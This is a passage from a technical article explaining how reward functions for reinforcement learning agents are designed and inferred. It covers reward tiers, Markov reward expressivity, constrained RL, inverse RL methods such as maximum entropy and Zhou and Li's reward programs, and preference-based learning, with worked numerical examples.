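The agent receives these amounts on every step it spends in a tier. Dropping the key returns it to the tier with the largest penalty, so it cannot gain by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

In experiments with Door-Key and two other MiniGrid tasks, agents learned faster from three tiers than from a reward of −1 per step and +1 at the goal. But the gaps between tiers grow quickly, which is a problem for neural networks because they usually need rewards in a narrow range. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, the higher tiers were so close to 0 that the agent could hardly tell them apart. In a grid with four rooms, more than five tiers slowed learning, even with the discount rate lowered to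 0.5 to shrink the gaps. In Door-Key, however, seven or nine tiers worked better than three or five.

The method also applies only to tasks that consist of reaching good states and avoiding bad ones. It cannot be used, for example, for the hungry and thirsty animal, which has to keep balancing two needs throughout its life.

### Calculating rewards from an ordering

For other kinds of task, the designer can state an ordering directly and let an algorithm look for rewards that produce it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of statement: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. Either ranking may be partial, so the designer doesn't have to compare every pair. The algorithm looks for a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and possibly the next state.

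The calculation works because a policy's expected return is linear in the rewards. Suppose there are three state-action pairs with unknown rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. One policy is expected to visit them 5, 1 and 4 times, counting later visits for less because of discounting, and another 2, 6 and 2 times. If the designer prefers the first policy, the rewards must satisfy

5r₁ + r₂ + 4r₃ > 2r₁ + 6r₂ + 2r₃

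which simplifies to 3r₁ + 2r₃ > 5r₂. Every comparison gives one such inequality. Linear programming, a standard technique for problems of this form, then finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If no positive margin is possible, no Markov reward produces the ordering. For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, which keeps the calculation manageable.

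For some simple tasks, no reward sizes give the required ordering. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and must press a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants it to use different colours in the two rooms but doesn't care which goes where. Let red and blue contribute a and b to the return in one room, and c and d in the other. The acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give a version of this example, and another in which an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes the same way.

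A reward that can depend on the past solves the problem. For example, a reward machine could record the colour of the last button pressed and reward the agent for pressing the other one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can induce some orderings of policies that Markov rewards cannot. Another solution is to use several reward functions together, which Miura (2023) shows, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. So when the linear program fails, the designer needs to change the structure of the reward, because no other choice of numbers will work.

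Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all environments, some sets had no suitable reward function, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

The main limitation is that the designer needs to know the environment's transition probabilities to calculate the expected visits. If they are uncertain, there may be no suitable reward function, because Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have one in each of two environments but none that works in both. Specifying a set of acceptable policies is also difficult, since someone who can write down a complete policy for Door-Key has already solved it and could simply program the agent. Ranking a few trajectories is more realistic, and it leads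 to inequalities much like Zhou and Li's constraints. For example, ignoring discounting, the requirement that reaching the goal beats ten rounds of the key loop is ?₁ + ?₂ + ?₄ > 10(?₄ + ?₅).

### Planning over the reward machine

A reward machine already contains an ordering of sorts, since it shows which steps lead towards success. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, turn this into numbers by treating the machine as a tiny environment of its own. They pretend that the agent can trigger any transition it likes in a single step, and calculate the value of each machine state u under the best choice of transitions:

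v(u) = highest value of [reward of a transition + γ × v(state it leads to)]

One example is the coffee task with an extra rule that the task ends in failure if the agent steps on a decoration. With a discount rate of 0.9, the value is 1 when the agent has the coffee, 0.9 when it doesn't, and 0 when the task is over. These values serve as potentials in potential-based shaping.

Camacho and colleagues use the negative of the value as the potential, so some of the rewards look strange. Fetching the coffee earns nothing, while stepping on a decoration before fetching the coffee earns 0.9. This is harmless in the long run because the shaping rewards add up to 0.9 on every trajectory that ends, whether the agent succeeds or fails. An agent that steps on a decoration gets its 0.9 sooner but loses the chance to earn 1 for delivering the coffee. In two grid worlds, agents learned faster with this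 shaping than with the same algorithm without it. In a third environment, where the agent moved continuously among coloured balls and used neural networks, the shaping made no difference.

A newer version appears in *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), a system in which a language model writes the reward machine and a vision-language model identifies events in images. The potential is the value itself, without the minus sign. Planning over the machine uses a smaller discount rate than training does because, according to Parac and Ardon, a single transition of the machine usually takes the agent many steps.

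The smaller rate also makes the reward for fetching the coffee positive. Suppose the agent's discount rate is 0.99 and the machine's is 0.9. Their formula also discounts the reward for the transition, so the value is 0.9 with the coffee and 0.81 without it. Fetching the coffee then earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.081. If both rates were 0.99, the two values would be 0.99 and 0.9801, and fetching the coffee would earn exactly 0. In an 8 × 8 grid with coloured shapes, agents learned faster with this kind of shaping than with the machine's rewards alone.

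Zhou and Li object that planning over the automaton ignores how hard each transition is in the environment. They describe a machine with a starting state A, a finished state B and an intermediate state C. The agent can go from A to B directly or through C. Getting to C is easy, but getting from C to B is so hard that the direct route is more likely to succeed. If the designer rewards the transition from A to C, the agent may spend much of its training on the detour.

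With made-up numbers, suppose the direct route reaches B on 10% of attempts. The detour reaches C on 80% of attempts but continues to B on only 5% of those, so it reaches B on 4% of attempts overall. If reaching B earns a reward of 1 and reaching C earns 0.3, the average reward per attempt is 0.1 for the direct route and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.04 = 0.28 for the detour. The agent therefore has a good reason to prefer the detour, even though it reaches B less often.

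In this exact case, however, planning over the machine would not reward the detour. A and C are both one transition away from B, so they have the same value, and moving to C earns no more than staying put. Planning would reward the detour if the better route had more milestones, such as A to D to E to B. With Parac and Ardon's formula and the discount rates above, moving from A to C earns 0.081, while moving from A to D earns −0.008. C gets the larger reward because it is fewer transitions from the end, although D may be much closer in practice. The values are used as potentials, so the best policy stays the same, but in a large environment an agent may run out of training time before finding it. Zhou and Li address this by looking at how an expert does the task.

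### Limits instead of prices

A designer may know how much time in lava is acceptable without knowing how large the penalty for each step should be. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets limits on quantities such as time in lava. The agent maximises its main reward while staying within those limits, and the algorithm computes how heavily to penalise each quantity.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to characters in video games. They first showed that ordinary weights can work badly. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, the agents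 met it at every penalty, and many also did well at the main task. With the first two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a good agent that met both. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did.

A finer grid might have found some, but fixed penalties also have a more basic problem. Suppose a short cut keeps the agent in lava for 2% of its steps, a longer route avoids lava entirely, and the limit is 1%. If the two routes take about the same number of steps but the short cut earns more, the best solution is to use each about half the time. A fixed penalty either makes one route better than the other or leaves them tied, so it gives the agent no reason to mix them in the right proportion.

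Roy and colleagues' method adjusts the penalty during training. Each unwanted event has a multiplier λ, and the agent receives its main reward minus λ for every step on which the event occurs. The algorithm regularly measures how often this happens and changes the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured rate − limit), but never below 0

Here η is a step size. If η is 1, the limit is 1% and the agent spends 11% of its steps in lava, the penalty for each step in lava rises by 0.1. Once the rate drops below 1%, the penalty starts to fall. The multiplier is in effect the weight that the designer would otherwise have to guess.

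The method worked for each of five requirements separately. When the researchers imposed an impossible requirement (never touching the ground) for most of the training, its multiplier kept growing until learning broke down. Making the weights on the main reward and all the constraints add up to 1 fixed this. An agent with all five requirements at once satisfied them but did not pursue the goal, because it had found a safe way to behave and any attempt at the task would have broken a limit. Adding success itself as a requirement, at a rate of 99%, solved this. Learning was fastest when the algorithm also used that requirement's multiplier to increase the weight on the main reward. With this addition, the method also handled four requirements in a much larger game world.

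A designer can also fix the multiplier and put a hard limit on the cost. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this for a simulated cleaning task and derives a formula that turns the limit into a bound on performance under the true reward. The formula is specific to that task, which has a deliberate, known gap between the proxy reward and the true one, and designers rarely know the gap so precisely.

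Limits are easiest to state when the cost is the frequency of a recognisable event. "In lava at most 1% of the time" has a clear meaning before anyone trains an agent, and rescaling the main reward doesn't change it. Other costs lack this advantage. Roy and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find a reasonable limit.

A fixed penalty per occurrence works better than a limit when the designer cares about every occurrence. With a limit of 1%, an agent has no incentive to reduce its time in lava from 0.9% to 0.1%, even if it would give up almost no other reward by doing so. Limits are also hard to enforce on very rare events. If the limit is one crash per million steps and the algorithm updates the multiplier every 10,000 steps, an agent that crashes ten times too often will still have no crash in about nine updates out of ten.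 The multiplier falls slightly after each of these updates and jumps after a crash, so it is a noisy guide to the right penalty. A limit for the self-driving car, where one crash in 10,000 trips is already too many, is therefore easy to state but hard to enforce through trial and error.

Setting a limit still implies a penalty for what it limits. If the multiplier for lava settles at 5 while reaching the goal earns 1, the agent is giving up the equivalent of about five goals to avoid one more step in lava. A designer who finds that absurd can relax the limit. The multiplier also depends on the environment in which the agent learned it. On a map with more lava, the same 1% limit could require a much higher penalty.

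## Inferring the numbers from demonstrations

People who can't say how large the reward for picking up a key should be can often still demonstrate how to use the key to open a door. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000. Early methods assumed that a designer had already chosen the features and that the reward was a weighted sum of them, so only the weights had to be inferred.

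Weights can be said to explain the demonstrations if the expert's behaviour is the best possible under the resulting reward function. Weights of zero meet this definition, because all behaviour is equally good when nothing earns a reward. One remedy, the margin method, is to look for weights under which the demonstrated trajectory beats every alternative by a set amount. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method is fragile because real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and because the features leave out things the expert cared about. For example, if a driver misses a turning, there may be no weights under which that trip beats every alternative by the set amount.

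### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that experts usually choose good trajectories but not always the best one. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and a missed turning is improbable but not impossible. The name comes from a principle for choosing between distributions. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average feature values as the demonstrations, and this one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds no further preferences.

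The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. An algorithm can find them by repeatedly adjusting each weight in proportion to a simple difference:

gradient for wᵢ = expert's average of φᵢ − model's average of φᵢ

Suppose a feature is 1 if the agent unlocks the door during a run and 0 otherwise. The experts always unlock it, so their average is 1. The model, with a weight of 0 on this feature, unlocks it in 30% of runs. The difference is 0.7, and with a step size of 0.5 the weight rises to 0.35. This multiplies the odds of unlocking by e^0.35 ≈ 1.42, so the model now unlocks the door in about 38% of runs. The next difference is 0.62, which raises the weight to 0.66 and the unlocking rate to 45%.

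These experts unlock the door in every run, but no finite weight makes the model do the same. The model unlocks it in 99% of runs at a weight of 5.4 and 99.9% at 7.8, so the weight keeps growing until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large weights. If the experts had unlocked the door in 90% of runs, the weight would settle at about 3.0. The size of an inferred weight therefore depends on how consistent the experts are as well as on how much they care about unlocking the door.

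When all the differences are zero, the model and the experts have the same average for every feature, so they earn the same average reward under any weights, including the experts' true ones. Someone who only wants an agent that performs as well as the experts in the same environment can stop there, even though other weights might fit the demonstrations equally well. This guarantee requires the experts' true reward to be a weighted sum of the chosen features.

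Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on 12 weeks of recorded trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described how many miles of each kind of road and how many turns of each kind a route contained. After learning from a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes for the other 7,403. On average, its most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver actually drove, compared with 75.3% for the margin method and 72.4% for the fastest route.

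The improvement over the fastest route is modest, but the weights are easy to read. Ziebart and colleagues expressed them in seconds by fixing the penalty for interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. For example, each additional road segment added a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds to its other penalties.

Researchers have to recalculate the model's average whenever the weights change. On a known road network, an efficient algorithm can do this exactly. In most other environments, researchers train an agent on the current weights and measure what it does. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most inverse reinforcement learning as a loop of two coupled steps, one for the reward function and one for the policy.

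### Why a reward program needs another method

Zhou and Li could not simply apply the same gradient to Door-Key, because some of the holes in their sketch are inside conditions. The sketch stops penalising the agent for closing the door once the total penalty would exceed ?₂, the reward for unlocking it. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 and the agent unlocks the door once and closes it three times.

| ?₂ | Reward for unlocking | Penalties for closing | Total |
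|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.40 | 0.19 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 |

Between 0.50 and 0.59, the total rises exactly as fast as ?₂. At 0.60 the third penalty takes effect and the total suddenly drops. The gradient at 0.59 measures only the slope at that point, so an algorithm that follows it could step past 0.60 without detecting the drop beforehand.

The algorithm adjusts a probability distribution over hole values instead of the values themselves. A small neural network, the sampler, outputs a mean and a variance for each hole, which define a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm draws 16 sets of values from it, runs and scores the 16 resulting programs, and shifts the distribution towards the values that scored well. The programs don't need to be differentiable, because the algorithm only has to run them.

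For a single hole, each draw pushes the mean by

score × (drawn value − mean) ÷ variance

and the algorithm averages these pushes. Suppose the mean for the key reward ?₄ is 0.3 and the variance is 0.01. A draw of 0.4 scores 2 and a draw of 0.2 scores 1. The pushes are 2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01 = 20 and 1 × (−0.1) ÷ 0.01 = −10, with an average of 5. With a step size of 0.001, the mean rises to 0.305. A sharp edge like the one at 0.60 causes no special difficulty, because draws fall on both sides of it and the scores reflect the difference.

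### Scoring a candidate program

A candidate program should score well if an agent that follows it would be hard to tell from the experts. To measure this, Zhou and Li train a second neural network, which assigns its own reward f to every step. Together with the candidate program's reward l for the same step, it gives the probability that the step came from an expert:

P(expert) = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + exp(l))

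If f is −0.5 and l is −2, the probability is 82%. If l is also −0.5, the probability is 50%, and the classifier, called the discriminator, cannot tell where the step came from. The algorithm trains f to classify steps correctly and trains the sampler to find programs that cause misclassifications. Researchers call this method adversarial because the two networks are trained toward opposing goals.

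The exponential of l is used in place of a probability here, so l should never be positive. But designers use positive rewards to signal approval. Zhou and Li therefore have the sampler also learn a constant, which they subtract from every step's reward when they score a program but not when they train the agent.

Scoring also requires trajectories that are typical of each candidate program, and training 16 agents in every round would take far too long. Zhou and Li train only one agent and reweight its trajectories, a technique known as importance sampling. The weight of a trajectory is proportional to

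exp(return under the candidate program) ÷ probability of the agent's actions

Suppose the agent's policy gives the actions in one trajectory a probability of 0.4 and those in another 0.1, and a candidate program gives the two trajectories returns of 0 and 1. The raw weights are 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 and 2.72 ÷ 0.1 = 27.2, which become 8% and 92% after rescaling. The second trajectory counts for much more because it has the higher return and the agent rarely produces it. However, reweighting cannot add missing behaviour, so if the agent has never unlocked the door, none of its trajectories show what a program that rewards unlocking would lead to.

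Zhou and Li enforce the symbolic constraints with a penalty on the sampler. Each constraint is an expression that must not exceed zero, such as ?₄ + ?₅ for the key loop. If the reward is 0.5 for picking up the key and −0.1 for dropping it, the expression equals 0.4 and the penalty pushes both values down. The penalty is zero when the expression is zero or negative. Zhou and Li multiply the penalty by 100 million, so it overrides everything else. They apply it only to the means, because a Gaussian always gives some probability to values that break a constraint.

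One round of the algorithm then goes as follows:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program with the mean hole values rewards each step.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent's policy.
3. The sampler draws 16 sets of hole values, and the algorithm calculates what rewards each would have given on the same trajectories.
4. The discriminator's network learns from the expert's steps and the agent's.
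5. The sampler shifts towards the programs that led to more false classifications, subject to the constraints.

Running 16 programs on every trajectory could be slow, because the programs repeatedly search the agent's history. Zhou and Li instead run the sketch once on each trajectory with its holes blank, to work out facts such as how often the agent has closed the door. Filling in the 16 sets of numbers afterwards takes little computation.

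### Symbolic reward machines

A few months later, *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022) applied the same idea to reward machines. A symbolic reward machine can count events as well as respond to them, and it can have holes in its rewards and in the conditions for moving between states.

Their machine for KeyCorridor uses counters to encourage searching without letting it become an end in itself. Suppose finding the key is worth 0.5, opening a door earns 0.1 and closing one costs 0.1. The machine pays for opening a door only as long as

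0.5 − (number of doors opened) × (0.1 + 0.1) > 0

so the agent receives 0.1 for each of the first two doors and nothing for the third. When it finds the key, the machine subtracts the 0.2 it has already paid and gives the agent 0.3. The agent gets some of its reward early, but it can't earn more than 0.5 in total by opening doors and finding the key.

The two papers also use different inference methods. In the first, the program's rewards are part of the discriminator. In the second, the discriminator compares f with the agent's own action probabilities, as in earlier adversarial methods, and Zhou and Li treat f as a noisy measurement of the rewards that the machine should give. This makes sampling easier, because the sampler looks for hole values that minimise the squared differences between the machine's rewards and f, and doesn't need to reweight trajectories for each candidate.

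When a hole is the reward for one event, its inferred value is close to an average. If f gives one instance of picking up the key a reward 0.5 higher than an ordinary step and another instance a reward 0.9 higher, the best single value is 0.7. An extra term in turn pulls f towards rewards that the machine can express.

### Results in MiniGrid

Zhou and Li tested both methods on Door-Key, KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. In ObstructedMaze, the agent has to reach a ball in a locked room, but the keys are hidden in boxes and other balls block the doors. For each task, they inferred the numbers from ten demonstrations in a small environment, then used the same numbers to train new agents in larger environments.

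| Task | Environment for inference | Larger environments |
|---|---|---|
| Door-Key | 8 × 8 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
| KeyCorridor | Smallest version | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 grids |
| ObstructedMaze | 2 rooms | 9 rooms |

With reward programs, agents learned all three small tasks in fewer steps than agents trained on MiniGrid's default reward. They needed fewer steps even than AGAC, an algorithm that has a built-in incentive to explore and had achieved the best previous results on KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze. The inferred numbers also sped up learning in the larger environments. GAIL and GAN-GCL, adversarial methods that learn from demonstrations with neural networks and no sketch, scored close to zero in Door-Key and failed in KeyCorridor.

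GAIL and GAN-GCL failed, but they had to learn from ten demonstrations that keys and doors matter, while Zhou and Li's sketches contained that knowledge from the start. The comparison therefore shows that a sketch helps a great deal when there are few demonstrations, but not how much the inferred numbers contribute.

The sketches are also why so few demonstrations were enough. The Door-Key sketch has only five holes to fill, while a neural network has thousands of values to learn. Cutting the number of demonstrations from ten to one did not change how quickly agents reached a good score in Door-Key or KeyCorridor. In ObstructedMaze, the reward program still worked well with six demonstrations but did much worse with fewer. The symbolic reward machine worked with just one demonstration even in ObstructedMaze, although the target score there was 0.7 instead of the 0.8 used in the other two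 tasks.

### Were the inferred numbers needed?

Zhou and Li give an example of badly chosen numbers from KeyCorridor, where they built an ordinary reward machine and set its rewards by hand. It gave 1 for picking up the target, 0.5 for unlocking the door, 0.1 each for opening a door and for dropping the key after using it, and −0.1 for closing a door or picking the used key up again. Agents made no progress in five million steps, even though these values look sensible. A likely reason is that the machine kept rewarding the agent for opening doors, however many it had already tried, and gave no reward for finding the key.

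Agents did learn when Zhou and Li put the same numbers into a symbolic reward machine with counters, so changing the structure was enough to produce some learning. They learned better after two manual changes to the numbers, and best with numbers inferred from demonstrations. Zhou and Li did not try inferred numbers in the ordinary machine, so it is unknown whether better numbers alone could have enabled agents to learn there.

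The random sets of valid numbers mentioned earlier are a more direct test because they leave the structure unchanged. Zhou and Li tried such sets in both papers and also tried inferring the numbers with weaker constraints or none.

| Change | Reward programs | Symbolic reward machines |
|---|---|---|
| Random values that satisfy the constraints | Door-Key: slower than inferred values. KeyCorridor: slower than the default reward. ObstructedMaze: good early on, then declining | Door-Key: some learning. KeyCorridor: no learning |
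| Inference without constraints | Door-Key: about as fast as the default reward | Door-Key: successful but slower. KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze: poor performance |
| Inference with sign constraints only | KeyCorridor: faster than the default reward but less stable | KeyCorridor: as good as with all constraints, and faster. ObstructedMaze: about as good |

The first row is the best evidence that demonstrations add something. All the reward functions compared there had the same structure and constraints, and the inferred values did better than each of the three random sets. In Door-Key the difference was mainly in speed, but in KeyCorridor only the inferred values gave a useful reward function. A designer who tried dozens of random sets might well find a good one, but would have to train an agent for each.

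The other two rows are less consistent. Signs alone were enough in both papers, but adding the relational constraints made training steadier in one and slower in the other. Zhou and Li suggest that the relational constraints ruled out some good values. Designers who have demonstrations should therefore be surer of a constraint before adding it, since a wrong constraint overrides the evidence from the demonstrations.

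Some of the difference between the constrained and unconstrained agents in Door-Key could also be due to a missing penalty. Both papers print the constraint on closing the door with its sign reversed. If the code used it that way, the program would almost never have penalised the agents for closing the door.

Numbers that work well in a small environment also don't always work best in a large one. Zhou and Li designed three symbolic reward machines for ObstructedMaze. The one that performed best with two rooms did worse than the other two with nine. Unlike the others, it waited until the agent had unlocked a door, then rewarded only the earlier steps that had made this possible. Zhou and Li think this made rewards too rare in the larger maze.

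### What the inferred numbers measure

If training works perfectly, f in these adversarial methods equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes that action in that state. Suppose an expert who is standing at the door with the key always unlocks it, but in an open room is equally likely to turn or to step forward. The logarithms are 0 and −0.69, so f is 0.69 higher for unlocking the door than for turning or stepping forward in the open room. An expert who cares enormously about reaching the goal and one who cares a little might both behave this way, and both would produce the same difference of 0.69.

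Such a number may still be very useful for training. Zhou and Li judged their numbers by how quickly agents learned to complete the task, and the numbers did well by that standard. They did not check whether the numbers matched anyone's view of what a key or an unlocked door is worth. That matters little in Door-Key, where only the goal is important. For a self-driving car, a collision penalty inferred this way would mostly reflect how reliably the demonstrators avoided collisions, and careful drivers may provide no examples of the risks they would accept.

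The experts' bad habits are another problem. The maximum-entropy model allows for random mistakes, but it treats a regular mistake as a preference. If experts close the door behind them in 40% of runs and the agent does so in 10%, the gradient for the door-closing weight is 0.3, so the weight rises. In Zhou and Li's framework, the constraint ?₃ ≤ 0 prevents this. Designers can use such constraints to overrule experts, but only on habits they anticipated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the assumption of an optimal expert and works with a set of feasible reward functions.

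All of Zhou and Li's experiments took place in grid worlds, where a program can easily detect when the agent has picked up a key. A robot with a camera would need a reliable detector for each event, and the detectors' errors would carry over to the inferred numbers. Writing the sketches also took considerable work. The ObstructedMaze program has about a dozen holes and has to identify which box contained the key to a particular door and which ball was blocking it. Both papers name reducing this human effort as the next step.

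### Letting a model write the features

*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) uses a vision-language model to choose the features. The model receives the environment's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration, and writes a Python function that calculates the features. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weights. Chen and colleagues divide the work this way because they think language models are good at recognising what matters in a task but bad at numerical trade-offs.

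All n features start with a weight of 1/n. The algorithm trains an agent on the weighted sum for a while, then compares the agent's feature totals with those of the demonstrations. Suppose a walking robot has one feature for moving forward and one for staying upright. The totals average 10 and 4 in the demonstrations, and 4 and 6 for the agent. The algorithm divides the differences, 6 and −2, by the sum of their absolute values, 8, to get 0.75 and −0.25. It multiplies these by a step size of 0.2 and adds the results to the weights, which change from 0.5 each to 0.65 and 0.45. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.59 and 0.41.

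This is the maximum-entropy gradient with two additions. Rescaling keeps features with large numerical values from dominating and stops the weights from growing without limit, as they did in the example of the experts who always unlock the door. When the weights were not rescaled, performance on a robot-hand task fell from 22.97 to 0.04.

If the agent still falls short of the demonstrations once the weights have settled, the structure may be missing something. The vision-language model therefore uses the remaining differences between the agent and the demonstrations to revise its features. Chen and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply in most tasks when they left out this revision.

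Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated robot tasks with five demonstrations each and compared it with Eureka, in which a language model writes the entire reward function, including the weights. ELEMENTAL did better on eight tasks, and its average improvement was 42.3%. On one of the eight, Eureka never produced a reward function that ran, and they counted this as a 100% improvement. Without that task, the average is 35%.

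Better weights are not the only possible explanation for ELEMENTAL's advantage over Eureka, because ELEMENTAL also had pictures and demonstrations that Eureka lacked. A version of ELEMENTAL that used no pictures but still set the weights by inverse reinforcement learning gives a closer comparison. It beat Eureka on five tasks and lost on four. Inferring the weights therefore seems to help mainly when the features are good. All these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may be better at choosing weights themselves.

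Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model was just reproducing published reward functions by changing a task in which a four-legged robot has to run. They reversed the order of the robot's sensor readings, reduced gravity, or made the robot run backwards. ELEMENTAL outperformed Eureka in all three variants, by 34% to 65%. Because ELEMENTAL infers weights from demonstrations, it can adjust to a change that would make memorized weights wrong.

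The method was slower than Eureka, with an average run taking 168 minutes compared with 68. The demonstrations were also unusually good. They came from policies that other reinforcement learning agents had learned, which is possible only when someone already has a working reward function. Chen and colleagues name the reliance on high-quality demonstrations as a limitation, so it is unclear how good the weights would be if they were inferred from five attempts by a person.

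*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a language model write the whole reward program from demonstrations, including the numbers. Gradient methods don't work on code, which is the same obstacle Zhou and Li faced. They draw numbers from a Gaussian, whereas GRACE has the language model edit the program. It shows the model examples that the current program scores wrongly, such as a demonstration state that gets a low reward, and the model proposes a new version. GRACE keeps the versions that best separate expert states from others. It then trains an agent on the best one and adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples, which can expose ways of earning reward without doing the task.

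Agents trained on GRACE's rewards did better than GAIL with ten demonstrations on all four simulated walking and running tasks, and better than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on three of them. Finding each reward function took around 2,000 calls to a language model. A designer who already knows the structure gives up some control with this method, because its edits can change the reward function's conditions as well as its numbers.

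*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also infers a reward over hand-chosen features, but for language models. A practitioner selects measurable features of a response, and a discriminator learns to use them to distinguish expert responses from the model's own. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's score.

### Inferring the reward machine itself

Demonstrations can also reveal the structure of a reward function when the designer has not supplied one. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the states and transitions of a reward machine from an expert's behaviour, along with the labelling function, which identifies the events that matter. It uses only the expert's policy and the squares the agent visits, with no rewards or labels.

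The method relies on differences in behaviour that the agent's position cannot explain. In the coffee task, an expert in the corridor sometimes heads for the coffee machine and sometimes for the office. If the expert acts differently on the same square after two histories, the reward machine must be in a different state after each. Every such pair of histories rules out some machines. Shehab and colleagues write these conditions as a logic problem and use a standard solver to find the machines that satisfy all of them.

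Shehab and colleagues tested this on a 4 × 4 grid. In one task, a robot patrolled four areas in a fixed order. Histories of up to nine steps were enough to recover the correct machine and the correct grouping of squares into areas, although the task could have required histories of 256 steps under the worst-case guarantee they prove. The solver's 36 solutions differed only in the names of the states and areas.

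Even nine steps produced about 414 million pairs of histories, taking up nearly 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a version that checks only selected pairs. It searches for two histories that lead to the same state in about half of the remaining candidate machines and to different states in the other half. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, about half of the candidates drop out. This version used 0.15 gigabytes for the pairs and about half the computing time. With the larger of two settings, it found the correct solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials.

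The method requires the exact probabilities of the expert's actions after each history. With a handful of demonstrations, one would have to estimate these, and a chance difference between two estimates could look like evidence for an extra state. The method also does not determine the sizes of the rewards. In an earlier paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), the same researchers inferred reward machines from policies without observing the rewards or the machine's states. Shehab and colleagues describe a two-step process in which inverse reinforcement learning fills in the rewards after the solver has found the machine. A designer could inspect the machine between the two steps and constrain its rewards before inferring them.

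## Inferring the numbers from comparisons between behaviours

Careful drivers never demonstrate the risks they would accept, but they can still say which of two trips they prefer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) show a person two trajectories and ask which is better, because people find some behaviours hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of a robot arm with many joints.

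### Cutting the space of weights

Suppose a reward function has two terms, a reward g for reaching the goal and a cost c for each step, with no discounting. A person prefers a run that reaches the goal in 40 steps to one that gives up after 10. The weights must then satisfy

g − 40c > −10c, so g > 30c

The same person would rather give up after 10 steps than reach the goal in 100, which means that g < 90c. The goal is therefore worth between 30 and 90 steps. The most useful next question is whether they would rather reach the goal in 70 steps or give up after 10, because it tests the middle of that range, 60. They will choose the goal only if it is worth more than 60 steps to them. Either answer halves the range, and six such questions, including this one, reduce its width from 60 steps to less than 1.

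On a graph with g on one axis and c on the other, g = 30c and g = 90c are straight lines through the origin, and each answer rules out everything on one side of a line. What remains is a wedge. For any weighted sum, preferring trajectory A to trajectory B means that

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₙΔₙ > 0

where Δᵢ is the value of feature i in A minus its value in B. With three weights the boundary is a plane, and with more it is the equivalent in higher dimensions, a hyperplane. The half of the space that survives is called a half-space. The boundaries all pass through the origin because only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

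Comparisons don't divide the possible values as cleanly when a reward program has holes in its conditions. In Zhou and Li's Door-Key sketch, the total penalty for closing the door cannot exceed ?₂, the reward for unlocking it. Suppose each closing carries a penalty of 0.2, and a person prefers a run that unlocks the door and closes it three times to a run that only picks up a key, for a reward of 0.05. This answer leaves four separate ranges for ?₂: 0.05 to 0.2, 0.25 to 0.4, 0.45 to 0.6, and anything above 0.65. An algorithm can still test individual values against the answer, but it can't rely on the remaining values forming a single region with flat sides.

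### Noisy answers

People sometimes give answers that contradict their own preferences, especially when the options are nearly equal. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by making the probability of each answer depend on the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy model applied to a choice between two trajectories. If their rewards are equal, the probability of choosing trajectory A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 4, the probability is 98%.

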